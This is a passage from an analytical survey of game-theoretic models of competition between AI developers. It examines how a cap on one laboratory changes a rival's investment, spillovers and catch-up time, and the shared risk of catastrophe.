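In the open-loop game, Alder never adjusts its plan to what Birch does. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each company instead observes the other's capability and reacts to it. In the first example, each cuts its yearly investment by about 0.057 for every unit of capability the other gains. This gives Birch a second reason to invest, because its progress leads Alder to invest less, and a weaker Alder takes less of Birch's business.

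Birch's investment is now

uⱼ = (p − bkᵢ + m)/(c(r + d)),

where m is the yearly value of discouraging Alder. Alder also invests to discourage Birch and settles at 10.3 instead of 10, so p − bkᵢ is about 4.85. The value of m is about 0.14, which brings Birch's investment to 1.0, much as before. About 3 percent of that investment is there to discourage Alder.

A cap of 8 removes this motive. Alder would like to grow but can't, so a small gain by Birch no longer changes what Alder does. Birch still ends up investing 1.2, because the fall in Alder's capability from 10.3 to 8 adds about 23 percent to Birch's investment, while the loss of the motive takes away about 3 percent. A cap just below the level Alder would have chosen anyway would hardly change Alder's capability but could still stop it from reacting, and Birch might then invest slightly less than with no rule.

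In other games, Birch has a strategic motive to hold back, and a cap on Alder removes that motive instead. Dixit's underdog would commit to a low effort to avoid provoking the favourite. Once a rule prevents the favourite from responding, the underdog has less reason to fear raising its own effort. Losing the strategic motive therefore slows Birch down if Alder would have responded to an increase by reducing its effort, and speeds Birch up if Alder would have responded by raising it.

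### How effort depends on the gap

So far the distance between the companies hasn't mattered in itself. It doesn't matter in one of the first differential games about research either. In the model of Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, the state is the knowledge that each company has accumulated, and the control is the rate u at which it acquires more, at a cost of u²/2 a year. A company with knowledge z has made the discovery with probability 1 − e^(−λz), where λ measures how productive knowledge is. The first to succeed wins a patent worth P today, and everyone gives up at a final date T. With two identical companies, each chooses

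u = 2λPe^(rt)/(3 − e^M), where M = λ²P(e^(rt) − e^(rT))/r.

The only variable in this formula is the date t. Each company's effort rises as the final date approaches. What it or its rival has learned so far doesn't affect its effort, because each new unit of knowledge is equally likely to be the one that completes the project, however much a company already has. For the same reason, the open-loop and Markov perfect equilibria coincide in this game. Reinganum warns that they generally don't, and that the result won't carry over to other assumptions about how knowledge leads to success.

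Reinganum puts the same upper limit on every company's effort and sets it too high to matter. Lowering the limit for Alder alone makes the cap one-sided. Birch's best effort is λ(P − v)e^(rt), where v is the value to Birch of still being in the race. A slower Alder raises v, so Birch slows down, as it does in Lee and Wilde's model. For example, suppose the final date is far away, the interest rate is negligible and λP is 15. With no rule, both companies acquire 10 units of knowledge a year. If a rule limits Alder to 5, Birch cuts back to 8.2. Similarly, Reinganum finds that extra rivals raise each company's effort when patents are perfect, though they may lower it if imitators earn enough.

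*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* includes this model among those in which nobody can pull ahead. A company can pull ahead in the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), where the outcome of research is uncertain and the companies respond to each other as the race unfolds. The leader makes a greater effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage patent race. Effort was also highest when the players were level in a laboratory experiment reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025).

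A small, similar example shows why. Alder and Birch compete in rounds, and the first to get three steps ahead wins 100. Each round is a Tullock contest whose winner advances one step. Each unit of effort costs 1. The table's last column shows what Birch would do if a rule capped Alder's effort at 5 for that round only.

| Birch's position | Alder's effort | Birch's effort | Birch's chance of winning the step | Birch's effort with Alder limited to 5 |
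|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps behind | 0.6 | 0.01 | 2% | 0.01 |
| One step behind | 12.2 | 2.8 | 19% | 4.6 |
| Level | 17.7 | 17.7 | 50% | 13.8 |
| One step ahead | 2.8 | 12.2 | 81% | 12.2 |
| Two steps ahead | 0.01 | 0.6 | 98% | 0.6 |

A company's expected profit from the rest of the race is 0.6 when it is one step behind, 18 when it is level and 72 when it is one step ahead. Companies that are level therefore have a strong incentive to win the next step. A company two steps behind gives up, because winning the round would only bring it to one step behind, where its expected profit is 0.6. The leader then has little reason to try either.

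A cap that narrows the gap increases Birch's effort. If a rule makes Alder lose one step of a two-step lead, Birch's effort rises from 0.01 to 2.8, and if the companies then draw level, it reaches 17.7. Politicians who fear that a cap will "wake up" a foreign rival seem to have something like this in mind. The fear is most reasonable when the rival is close enough that the cap could bring it level. If Birch would still be far behind after the cap, it barely responds.

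The effect of limiting Alder's effort depends on how far behind Birch is. When Birch is two steps behind, Alder is already making little effort, so the limit changes nothing. When Birch is one step behind, Birch raises its effort from 2.8 to 4.6, and its chance of drawing level in that round rises from 19 to 48 percent. When the companies are level, Birch reduces its effort because it can beat a restricted opponent with less.

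A temporary rule can therefore lead to more effort after it ends than before it began. Before the rule, with Birch one step behind, the companies' combined effort is 15. During the rule, it is below 10. If Birch draws level and the rule then ends, combined effort jumps to 35. How soon this could happen depends on how long the follower takes to catch up. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower that relies little on diffusion from the leader catches up sooner.

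The prediction that companies far behind will reduce their effort is the least certain part of this analysis. In practice, companies that fall behind often spend heavily to catch up, and a company can also stay in a race by gambling on an unusual approach that might close the gap in one jump. The example excludes such jumps by letting companies gain only one step at a time. If jumps are possible, Birch's effort should decline less sharply as it falls further behind, and a cap that narrows a wide gap would increase that effort by less.

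### After the uncovered company overtakes

Suppose the cap on Alder is permanent and Birch eventually passes Alder. In the example, Birch's effort falls from 17.7 to 12.2 when it moves one step ahead and to 0.6 when it is two steps ahead. Birch almost stops racing once Alder is no longer a threat, but by then Birch has nearly won.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a stronger conclusion about a race to a finishing line. The eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and if competition affects it at all, it does so only in the first stage. A Birch that is sure of winning would then choose the pace that suits it best. If it has a distance z left to cover, a prize V is waiting at the end and a speed of u costs u²/2 a year, its best speed is

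u = √(2rV) − rz.

Birch starts slowly and speeds up as the prize gets closer. It hurries only because it discounts later income, so a patient company would go very slowly.

A rule can increase the unregulated developer's investment and still delay the date when the first developer reaches the goal. Suppose again that Alder starts at 60 and Birch at 50, with a goal of 100, and that the prize is 100 and the interest rate is 5 percent. Suppose also that with no rule, Birch sees no chance of winning and stays out, and Alder covers its 40 points alone in about 20 years. If a rule freezes Alder at 60 permanently, Birch enters the race and starts investing. But Birch has 50 points to cover and no rival chasing it, so it takes about 31 years, more than a decade longer than Alder would have taken with no rule.

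A single prize is a doubtful description of AI development, because companies sell their systems every day. *The Power Game* is closer to that business. Part of the payoff goes to whichever laboratory solves a problem first, and the rest comes from repeated sales, on which the leader earns the difference in quality and the laggard earns nothing. If the two parts are equal in size, a small improvement is worth five times as much to a laboratory just ahead of its rival as to one just behind. The value of further progress also keeps growing with the lead, because business customers use better systems for longer and more valuable tasks. Birch would then have more reason to invest after passing Alder than before, even if Alder had no chance of catching up. In the first differential game, by contrast, overtaking makes no difference, because each unit of Birch's capability earns the same whether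 Birch is ahead or behind. The calculations in *The Power Game*, which is still a draft, are illustrations and don't use data from real laboratories.

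## Models with spillovers between developers

In the differential game without spillovers, Birch improved only through its own research, so a rule that raised its investment also raised its capability. With a spillover, a cap on Alder also deprives Birch of knowledge it was getting free, and Birch may not find it worthwhile to replace all of it.

### A leak from the leader to the follower

Birch's yearly payoff is still pkⱼ − bkᵢkⱼ − cuⱼ²/2, where kᵢ is Alder's capability, kⱼ is Birch's and uⱼ is Birch's investment. A one-way spillover changes only how Birch's capability grows:

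dkⱼ/dt = uⱼ + skᵢ − dkⱼ.

Each year, Birch picks up s units of capability for every unit that Alder has, while Alder learns nothing from Birch. This free knowledge arrives whether or not Birch does any research. It therefore has no effect on what one more unit of Birch's own research is worth, and Birch's investment is the same as before:

uⱼ = (p − bkᵢ)/(c(r + d)).

In the long run, the knowledge coming in each year replaces what goes out of date, so Birch's capability settles at

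kⱼ = (uⱼ + skᵢ)/d.

Suppose a rule lowers Alder's capability by one unit. Alder now takes less of Birch's business, so Birch raises its investment by b/(c(r + d)). But Birch also loses s units of free knowledge a year. Its long-run capability rises only if the first amount is larger:

b/(c(r + d)) > s.

With p = 10, b = 0.5, c = 10, r = 0.1 and d = 0.4, the left side is 0.1. The table shows what happens when a rule cuts Alder's capability from 10 to 8, for four sizes of spillover. In each case, Alder's earnings are set so that it would choose a capability of 10 without the rule.

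| s | Birch's investment, before and after | Free knowledge per year, before and after | Birch's long-run capability, before and after | Leakage in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0, then 1.2 | 0, then 0 | 2.5, then 3.0 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 1.0, then 1.2 | 0.5, then 0.4 | 3.75, then 4.0 | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.0, then 1.2 | 1.0, then 0.8 | 5.0, then 5.0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1.0, then 1.2 | 2.0, then 1.6 | 7.5, then 7.0 | −25% |

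Birch's investment rises by 20 percent in every row, but its capability rises only if s is below 0.1.

### Spending more and advancing less

In the last row, Birch adds 0.2 units of research a year but loses 0.4 units of free knowledge. To make up the whole loss, it would have to invest 1.4 units a year, and the last unit would cost 14. A unit of capability is worth only (10 − 4)/0.5 = 12 to Birch, so it stops at 1.2, where the last unit costs 12.

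Birch's research spending rises from 5 to 7.2 a year, an increase of 44 percent. It rises faster than Birch's research effort because cost increases with the square of effort. Birch can afford this because a weaker Alder leaves it more customers. Its long-run profit rises from 32.5 to 34.8 a year, even though its systems get worse.

If Alder withdraws its best systems on the first day, Birch's capability falls slowly, at first by 0.2 a year, and is still above 7.2 after two years. But Birch's budget jumps immediately, so the early evidence would suggest that the rule had made Birch speed up.

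Birch's profit is also a poor guide to its investment. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (Okumura, 2026) notes that a rival's research raises a company's profit through spillovers and lowers it through business stealing. If the spillovers have the stronger effect, a cap on Alder lowers Birch's profit, but Birch may still invest more. For example, if b is reduced from 0.5 to 0.1 in the row with s = 0.05, the companies compete less closely. The cap then lowers Birch's profit from 35.6 to 34.6 a year and its capability from 5.75 to 5.6, but raises its investment slightly, from 1.80 to 1.84. A foreign company could therefore sincerely oppose a rule on its competitor and still respond by investing more.

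### When knowledge flows both ways

Now suppose Alder also learns from Birch, at the same rate s. Birch's research now has a drawback, because some of it makes Alder a stronger competitor. It also has an extra benefit, because a stronger Alder leaks more knowledge back to Birch. In the open-loop equilibrium, Birch's long-run investment satisfies

cuⱼ = (p − bkᵢ − sbkⱼ/(r + d)) / (r + d − s²/(r + d)).

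The last term in the numerator represents the business that Birch loses by strengthening Alder, and the s² in the denominator represents the knowledge that comes back to Birch. With s = 0.2 and Alder at 10, the lost business has the larger effect, and Birch invests 0.85 a year instead of 1.0.

The effect of a rule then depends on whether Alder can still use what it learns. Alder can still build Birch's ideas into its own systems if the rule limits its research spending. Under a cap on capability, Alder's staff can read everything Birch publishes, but Alder may not release anything better than the cap allows. The table compares the two kinds of rule when both bring Alder down to 8.

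| Rule | Alder's capability | Birch's investment | Birch's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 0.85 | 7.1 |
| Limit on Alder's research spending | 8 | 1.11 | 6.8 |
| Cap on Alder's capability | 8 | 1.20 | 7.0 |

Under the capability cap, Birch no longer has to worry about helping its competitor, and its investment rises by 41 percent. Under the spending limit, its investment rises by 30 percent. In both cases, Birch still ends up less capable than it would be with no rule, because it replaces only part of the free knowledge it loses.

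If the companies don't compete for customers (b = 0), Birch loses no business when its ideas help Alder. Without any rule, Birch invests 2.4 a year, partly because Alder improves on its ideas and Birch benefits from those improvements. A limit on Alder's research spending leaves Birch's investment unchanged, but a capability cap lowers it to 2.0 because Birch's ideas no longer improve Alder's systems.

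These calculations assume a permanent cap. If the cap is temporary, Alder can store what it learns and use it all on the day the cap ends. Birch would then have a reason to publish less or hold back research as that day approaches.

### When the leader's progress makes research more productive

So far, the spillover has been added to what Birch's own research produces. Alder's progress may instead make that research more productive, for example by giving Birch better tools or showing which approaches are worth trying. Suppose each unit of Birch's research yields kᵢ/10 units of capability, or one unit when Alder is at 10 and 0.8 when Alder is at 8. With b = 0.5 and no other spillover, the cap now lowers Birch's investment from 1.0 to 0.96 a year, because the fall in productivity slightly outweighs the gain in customers. Birch's capability falls from 2.5 to 1.9. *Spillover feedback loops and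 strategic complements in R&D* (Chalioti, 2019) examines industries in which spillovers raise marginal productivity and companies' research decisions are strategic complements.

A spillover can also turn research efforts from substitutes into complements through the product market. The best-known example is the model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two companies sell the same product. Each first chooses an amount of research x, at a cost of γx²/2, and then decides how much to produce. One unit of research lowers a company's own cost per item by one and its rival's by β, where β is between zero and one. If each extra item sold lowers the price by one, Birch's profit is

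(1/9)[M + (2 − β)xⱼ + (2β − 1)xᵢ]² − γxⱼ²/2.

M is the most that any customer would pay for the product minus the starting cost of making it. The term in square brackets is three times Birch's sales. A fall in Birch's cost raises its sales twice as much as an equal fall in Alder's cost reduces them. One unit of Alder's research therefore adds 2β to the bracketed term and subtracts 1 from it.

The more Birch sells, the more it gains from cutting its cost per item. If β is below one half, Alder's research reduces Birch's sales and so weakens Birch's reason to do research, which makes their efforts strategic substitutes. If β is above one half, Alder's research increases Birch's sales and strengthens that reason, which makes their efforts strategic complements.

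D'Aspremont and Jacquemin used the model to study joint research agreements. They found that companies do more research when they decide on it together than when they decide separately, if β is above one half. The table applies their formula to a one-sided rule that halves Alder's research, with M = 100 and γ = 2. The last column shows the total fall in Birch's cost per item from its own research and the spillover.

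| β | Birch's research, before and after | Birch's cost reduction, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6, then 34.3 | 28.6, then 34.3 |
| 0.2 | 26.3, then 28.8 | 31.6, then 31.4 |
| 0.5 | 22.2, then 22.2 | 33.3, then 27.8 |
| 0.8 | 17.5, then 16.7 | 31.6, then 23.7 |

The rule increases Birch's research spending only if β is below one half, and increases its progress only if β is below about 0.19. Between those values, the rule makes Birch spend more but progress less. The well-known threshold of one half is therefore the wrong one for a regulator who cares about speed. Unlike that threshold, the lower one depends on γ, the cost of research.

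The size of β depends on the industry. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (an erratum to the original article), d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) expect general research to leak more than applied development, and companies with standardised products to absorb other companies' results more easily. By this reasoning, a new training method would spread more readily than the engineering behind a particular product.

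The direction of spillovers also matters. Amir and Wooders, in *One-Way Spillovers, Endogenous Innovator/Imitator Roles, and Research Joint Ventures*, study a game in which research efforts are strategic substitutes, meaning that each company does less research when the other does more. Two initially identical companies always end up doing different amounts of research, one as an innovator and the other as an imitator. In such an industry, the imitator's smaller budget is partly a response to the innovator's larger one, so a rule that held back the innovator would give the imitator a reason to do more.

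### A leader that already holds back

Spillovers also affect the leader's decisions, because Alder has less reason to make discoveries if it knows they will soon help Birch. *Research among Copycats* (Smrkolj and Wagener, 2014) models the consequences as a differential game in which each company reacts to the other's progress. Each company's cost falls with its own research and with a share of its rival's, and a company may leave the market or never enter it.

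Smrkolj and Wagener find that easier copying can make it harder for a laggard to catch up. Once the leader's costs are low, further research benefits the leader less and the laggard more, so the leader does little of it and the laggard has little new to copy. Smrkolj and Wagener contrast this with an earlier open-loop game by Cellini and Lambertini, in which larger spillovers always lowered long-run costs.

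Capping a leader that is already doing little research would reduce the spillovers to its rival by less than the simple games above suggest. The rival would lose more if the leader were still investing heavily. Smrkolj and Wagener find that companies may invest heavily in the early stages of a technology if spillovers are low, because a company that falls behind under those conditions has trouble recovering.

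### Empowerment and the size of the gap

In the formula that Sorokin and Matros use to allow for empowerment, Alder's chance of winning is

½ + (x − y)(g − h(x + y) + axy),

where x is Alder's effort, y is Birch's, and g and h are positive constants. A negative value of a means empowerment, so Alder's effort makes Birch's more effective as long as Alder is putting in more.

With a negative a, empowerment reverses the pattern of the Tullock contest, so Birch's best response is lowest, rather than highest, when the two sides are level. For example, if the prize is worth 1, g = h = 1, a = −4, and each unit of effort costs Alder 0.2 and Birch 0.6, then with no rule Alder's effort is 0.273 and Birch's is 0.167. Capping Alder's effort at 0.153 lowers Birch's to 0.153 as well. A tighter cap of 0.05 raises Birch's effort to 0.171, and shutting Alder out completely raises it to 0.2.

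In this case, a moderate cap slows Birch, but a severe one makes it try harder than it did before the cap. The reversal happens because Sorokin and Matros define empowerment by which developer is currently putting in more effort. Once the cap pushes Alder's effort below Birch's, Birch becomes the leader, and a weaker Alder makes Birch's effort more effective. This seems a doubtful description of a follower that depends on the leader's published research, since the follower would have nothing to read if the leader stopped work. Sorokin and Matros caution that their model is static and that it uses a single constant to represent many features of an industry, such as patents, reverse engineering and staff who change jobs. They use the model to compare industries rather than stages of a race.

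### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Capability does build up in the earlier game, but there Birch learns from everything Alder has, even what Birch already knows. Suppose instead that it learns only from the gap between them and closes a share δ of that gap each year. Its capability now changes at the rate uⱼ + δ(kᵢ − kⱼ) − dkⱼ. Anything Birch works out for itself leaves it less to copy, which makes its own research less valuable. Capping Alder now raises Birch's long-run capability only if

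b/(c(r + d + δ)) > δ.

With the earlier numbers, the turning point falls from 0.1 to about 0.085. If δ is 0.2, a cap of 8 on Alder raises Birch's investment from 0.71 to 0.86, again by 20 percent, but lowers Birch's capability from 4.5 to 4.1.

*Agreements Have a Clock* models two rival countries with a spillover of this kind, called diffusion. The follower advances through its own research and by closing a fixed share of its gap with the leader each month. In the full model, the follower's research speeds up as its computing power grows and as better AI systems help with the work. To show how diffusion works, it is enough to use a simpler version in which the follower's own research advances at a constant speed a.

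If the leader halts with a lead of G₀, the follower's own research closes the same distance every month, while diffusion closes a share of whatever distance remains. The *catch-up time*, or how long the leader could halt before the follower draws level, is

T = ln(1 + δG₀/a)/δ.

If the leader had kept going and the follower had matched its speed, the follower would have reached the leader's current level in time G₀/(a + δG₀), called the raw lead. The raw lead is always shorter than the catch-up time, because diffusion fades as the gap closes.

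The paper assumes a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, based on the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. For the catch-up time to be twice the lead, diffusion must at first supply about 80 percent of the follower's progress, or 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research. The full model puts this share at 81 percent. The table shows results from the simpler version of the model, starting on the day the leader halts, with the initial gap set at 100 points.

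| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Follower's points per month | Share from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 | 80% |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 | 70% |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 | 55% |
| 9 | 12 | 5.0 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0% |

By the time the follower catches up with the halted leader, it has slowed to a fifth of its original speed, and it gets there six months later than it would have if the leader had kept going. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would not slow down when the leader halted, and in the full model it would catch up in 6.0 months.

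The 81 percent is calculated from the two assumed times and is sensitive to them. It is not a measurement of how much AI developers learn from each other. With the same 12-month catch-up time, the diffusion share in the simpler version would be 94 percent for a raw lead of four months and 58 percent for a lead of eight months.

### Slowing down without being overtaken

A leader that slows down but doesn't stop may keep its lead forever. If it advances at a constant speed v, the gap moves towards (v − a)/δ, where a is the speed of the follower's own research. The follower therefore never overtakes a leader whose speed is at least a. It eventually passes a slower leader, unless that leader reaches the finish first. In the example, a is 3.4 points a month, about a fifth of the leader's original speed.

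The threshold allows an even larger cut in computing power than in research speed. In the full model, the follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed when both have the same capability. Research speed rises only with the square root of computing power, so the leader can match that speed by putting about 0.86 percent of its computing power into capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If it puts in only 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

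A leader whose speed is just above the threshold stays ahead, but it could later pause only very briefly without losing its lead. Even if the leader in the example keeps half its original speed, its lead shrinks from 100 points towards 37, and the time needed to close it falls from 12 months to about 6.8. A government that wanted the option of a full halt later would need to keep its developers moving much faster than the threshold speed.

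It could also try to slow diffusion, for instance by protecting research secrets better. Halving the diffusion rate in the full model lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

### A follower that never changes its plans

*Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the follower always runs at full speed. The path of its research effort is fixed in advance, so the follower can't invest more when the leader stops, or less because the leader is no longer pulling away. The six-month delay in the example therefore measures lost spillovers and leaves out any investment response. The 12-month figure isn't evidence that rivals don't speed up, because the model assumes they don't.

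The catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of how such a response would change the catch-up time. If the leader's halt led the follower to speed up its own research by 20 percent, the time would fall from 12 months to 10.9, while a 20 percent slowdown would raise it to 13.4. To catch up in the original six months, the follower would have to do its own research about 3.2 times as fast. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, that would take roughly ten times as much computing power.

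For small changes, each 1 percent increase in the speed of the follower's own research shortens the catch-up time by 1 percent of the raw lead, or about two days when that lead is six months. Investment would have to rise a great deal to outweigh the lost spillovers in this example. That conclusion depends on the high diffusion share. A follower that already did most of its own research would lose less when the leader halted, so a smaller increase in investment could make up the loss.

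## Models in which all developers share the risk of catastrophe

In most of the models so far, a developer that loses the race loses only money. In the models in this section, any developer can cause a catastrophe that ruins all of them. Speed raises this risk for everyone, but each developer weighs only its own expected loss. If Alder's haste adds a percentage point to the risk, Alder ignores the expected loss to Birch. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) brought this idea into the formal study of AI, with a model in which teams decide once how much safety to give up for speed.

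A rule on Alder affects Birch in two new ways. It makes Birch's future safer, which might tempt Birch to take more risks. It also makes Birch more likely to win, so Birch has more to lose from a catastrophe and might become more careful.

### How much speed a laboratory wants

The economist Li Gan calculates both effects in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which is also the source of the earlier calculation about holding back one laboratory. In the model, three laboratories go through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research. When the laboratories race, that share is 50 percent and the period lasts 18 months. Halving the share adds only about four months, because computing power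 keeps growing.

The *hazard* is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Added up over the whole period, it gives the cumulative hazard. Faster research usually raises this total because it leaves less time to learn how to make the systems safe. A laboratory's payoff is

U = S × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp).

S is the probability that no laboratory causes a catastrophe, T is the laboratory's arrival date in months, and r is the monthly discount rate. B is what the laboratory is worth if everyone survives, whether or not it wins, and Π is the extra prize for the commercial leader. The laboratory's chance of winning the prize, p, depends on when everyone arrives:

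p = e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all laboratories).

The number κ measures how much a head start matters. At Gan's value of 0.075, being a year ahead multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Arriving first doesn't guarantee winning, because customers can switch to a later model.

Suppose all three laboratories are level and the prize is 3B. Arriving a month earlier would raise one laboratory's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.05B. Since the laboratory can already expect 2B, this is a gain of 2.5 percent. Discounting adds 0.25 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent.

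The cost is the extra hazard. Let V be the amount by which cumulative hazard would fall if every laboratory took one month longer. One laboratory's haste adds only a third of V, so it keeps speeding up until V/3 equals 2.75 percent, or V equals about 8.3 percent. For N laboratories, the condition is

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

If a common rule served all three laboratories, V would only have to equal r, or 0.25 percent. Arriving together doesn't change anyone's chance of winning, so discounting is the only reason to hurry. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

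### When rivals slow down and when they speed up

Now suppose a rule slows Alder, one of the three. To find the response of the others, Gan takes the logarithm of the payoff, which turns the product into a sum:

ln U = ln S − rT + ln(B + Πp).

Cumulative hazard is a sum of separate contributions, so ln S is too. Alder's slowdown therefore raises ln S by the same amount, and S by the same proportion, whatever Birch does. Everything Birch might win or lose becomes more valuable in that proportion, so in this model Birch has no reason to change its speed or to take more risks because Alder is taking fewer.

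Alder's speed affects Birch's choice only through the last term, the contest for the prize. When Birch arrives a month earlier, that term rises by κ times

q(p) = Πp(1 − p)/(B + Πp).

The top of this fraction reflects how much a head start improves Birch's chance of winning, and it is largest when that chance is one half. The bottom is what Birch can already expect if everyone survives. Slowing Alder raises p, so if p starts at one third, both increase. Birch speeds up if the top grows by a larger proportion and slows down if the bottom does.

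Differentiating shows that q rises with p when B(1 − 2p) is greater than Πp². If all N laboratories start level, p is 1/N, and the condition becomes

Π/B < N(N − 2).

A slight restriction on one laboratory makes its rivals speed up if the prize is less than N(N − 2) times the surviving stake B, and slow down if the prize is larger than that. Equivalently, rivals slow down if the prize makes up more than (N − 2)/(N − 1) of the industry's value.

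| Number of laboratories | Rivals slow down if Π/B exceeds | Prize's share of industry value at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 8 | 67% |
| 5 | 15 | 75% |

With only two laboratories, the unregulated one slows down however small the prize for winning. Its chance of winning starts at one half, where a head start matters most, so a better chance can only give it more to lose in a catastrophe. The more laboratories there are, the larger the prize must be for the unregulated ones to slow down.

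In these models, extra effort increases the risk of catastrophe, and a company with better prospects has more to lose from the same increase in risk. In an ordinary contest, by contrast, an extra unit of effort costs the same whether a company is winning or losing.

### One restricted laboratory out of three

Gan's main calculation has three laboratories and a prize of exactly 3B, which is on the boundary. A very slight restriction on Alder therefore changes nothing, but larger restrictions slow its rivals. The table shows the results when Alder is held to various research shares.

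| Alder's research share | Each rival's research share | Catastrophe probability, only Alder restricted | Catastrophe probability, common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no rule) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In the last row, the case from the earlier calculation, each rival's chance of winning rises from 33 to about 49 percent. A month's head start now adds 1.9 percentage points to that chance instead of 1.7, but a rival's expected payoff if everyone survives rises by almost a quarter. The proportional gain from speed therefore falls, and both rivals slow down.

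Most of the fall in risk comes from Alder itself. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the formula would give a probability of catastrophe of about 61 percent, so their response lowers the risk by only another four or five points. Each rival cuts its research share by almost a third but arrives only two months later, after 20 months instead of 18.

### How far the result depends on its inputs

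These numbers describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which based them on judgement rather than measurement. He assumed the prize share of one half, the discount rate and the 50 percent research share, then chose κ so that the laboratories would want to race at that share.

The direction of the response depends most on the prize share. The racing speed determines only the product of κ and π, so a small prize with a decisive head start can produce the same speed as a large prize with a less decisive one. The next table shows how the gain from a head start changes for Alder's two rivals as Alder drops out of contention. Gan gives results only for a prize of 3B, and the other rows apply his formula to other prizes.

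| Prize | Alder's chance falls from 33% to 20% | Alder's chance falls from 33% to 0% |
|---|---|---|
| One third of B | Rivals gain 6% more from speed | Rivals gain 7% more |
| Equal to B | 3% more | No change |
| 3B | 2% less | 10% less |
| 9B | 6% less | 18% less |

So a modest prize would reverse the response: in a market where the runners-up also do well, restricting one laboratory could slightly speed up the others.

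The rivals' slowdown also depends on the assumed danger. Gan repeats the main calculation with a catastrophe probability of 25 percent instead of 75. For laboratories to race at the same speed as before, κ must be much lower, about 0.01. Even a head start of two and a half years then changes the odds only modestly. Gan doesn't report the rivals' response in this case, but his formulas imply that the rivals would stay very close to 50 percent. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50 percent an equilibrium.

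Each laboratory in this model also chooses one research share for the whole period, so Birch can't wait to see Alder's progress before choosing. Safety effort is also fixed, though the laboratories race harder when Gan imposes more of it.

### If the laboratories share every discovery

Gan also considers laboratories that publish all their capability research immediately. These laboratories share a single frontier, so none can get ahead. Each laboratory's research moves everyone's arrival date and everyone's hazard in the same proportion, and they all want the slow pace that a common rule would set.

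A rule on Alder alone would not slow the frontier at all in this case, although Gan doesn't draw that conclusion. The equilibrium determines only the average research share, here 0.06 percent. If a rule reduced Alder's share to zero, its two rivals could each raise theirs to 0.09 percent, and both would want to because they still prefer the old pace. Leakage in research effort would be 100 percent. In the earlier spillover examples, the follower replaced only part of what it lost because each developer paid for its own research, whereas here the danger is the only drawback to research.

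### Restraint that relies on retaliation

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies watch each other and can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The level of capability that society can safely handle rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. Nobody is in danger while the more capable company stays within that limit, but both companies face a hazard once it goes beyond it. The less capable company does not add to the hazard.

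Each extra unit of capability raises a company's own profit at a proportional rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. Development costs nothing, so danger is the only reason to go slowly. *Pacing* means advancing at speed g, exactly along the safety limit. In the simplest case, the hazard λ is constant beyond the limit, and there are three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and no equilibrium in which they respond only to current positions keeps them pacing forever.
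- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

Both cutoffs depend on how the danger compares with the growth in profit from racing. A racing company gains 1 − g more capability per unit of time than a pacing one. If one company switches from pacing to racing and the other's speed stays the same, the first company's profit grows faster by (1 − g)α. If both switch, each company's profit grows faster by only (1 − g)(α − β), because each also loses profit from the other's progress.

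A company that is behind always races until it catches up, even when both companies intend to pace afterwards, because catching up brings it profit and adds no danger. The leader may pause or pace while it waits. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader on the safety limit has a small lead over a rival that will never slow down. The leader gets 0.340 per unit of its current profit if it paces until the rival catches up and then races, but 0.345 if it races straight away, so it races. It would slow down for a rival that paced after catching up.

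Suppose a rule holds Alder permanently to the safe speed. Fudenberg and Koh don't study this case, but their payoffs show what Birch would do. If Birch is behind, it races until it catches up, as it would without the rule. After that, its choice depends on whether Alder can react. The table uses the parameters of Fudenberg and Koh's example (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3) with a constant hazard of 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.

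| After Birch draws level | Birch's payoff per unit of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both companies pace | 0.400 |
| Birch races and Alder immediately races too | 0.345 |
| Birch races and the rule keeps Alder pacing | 0.417 |

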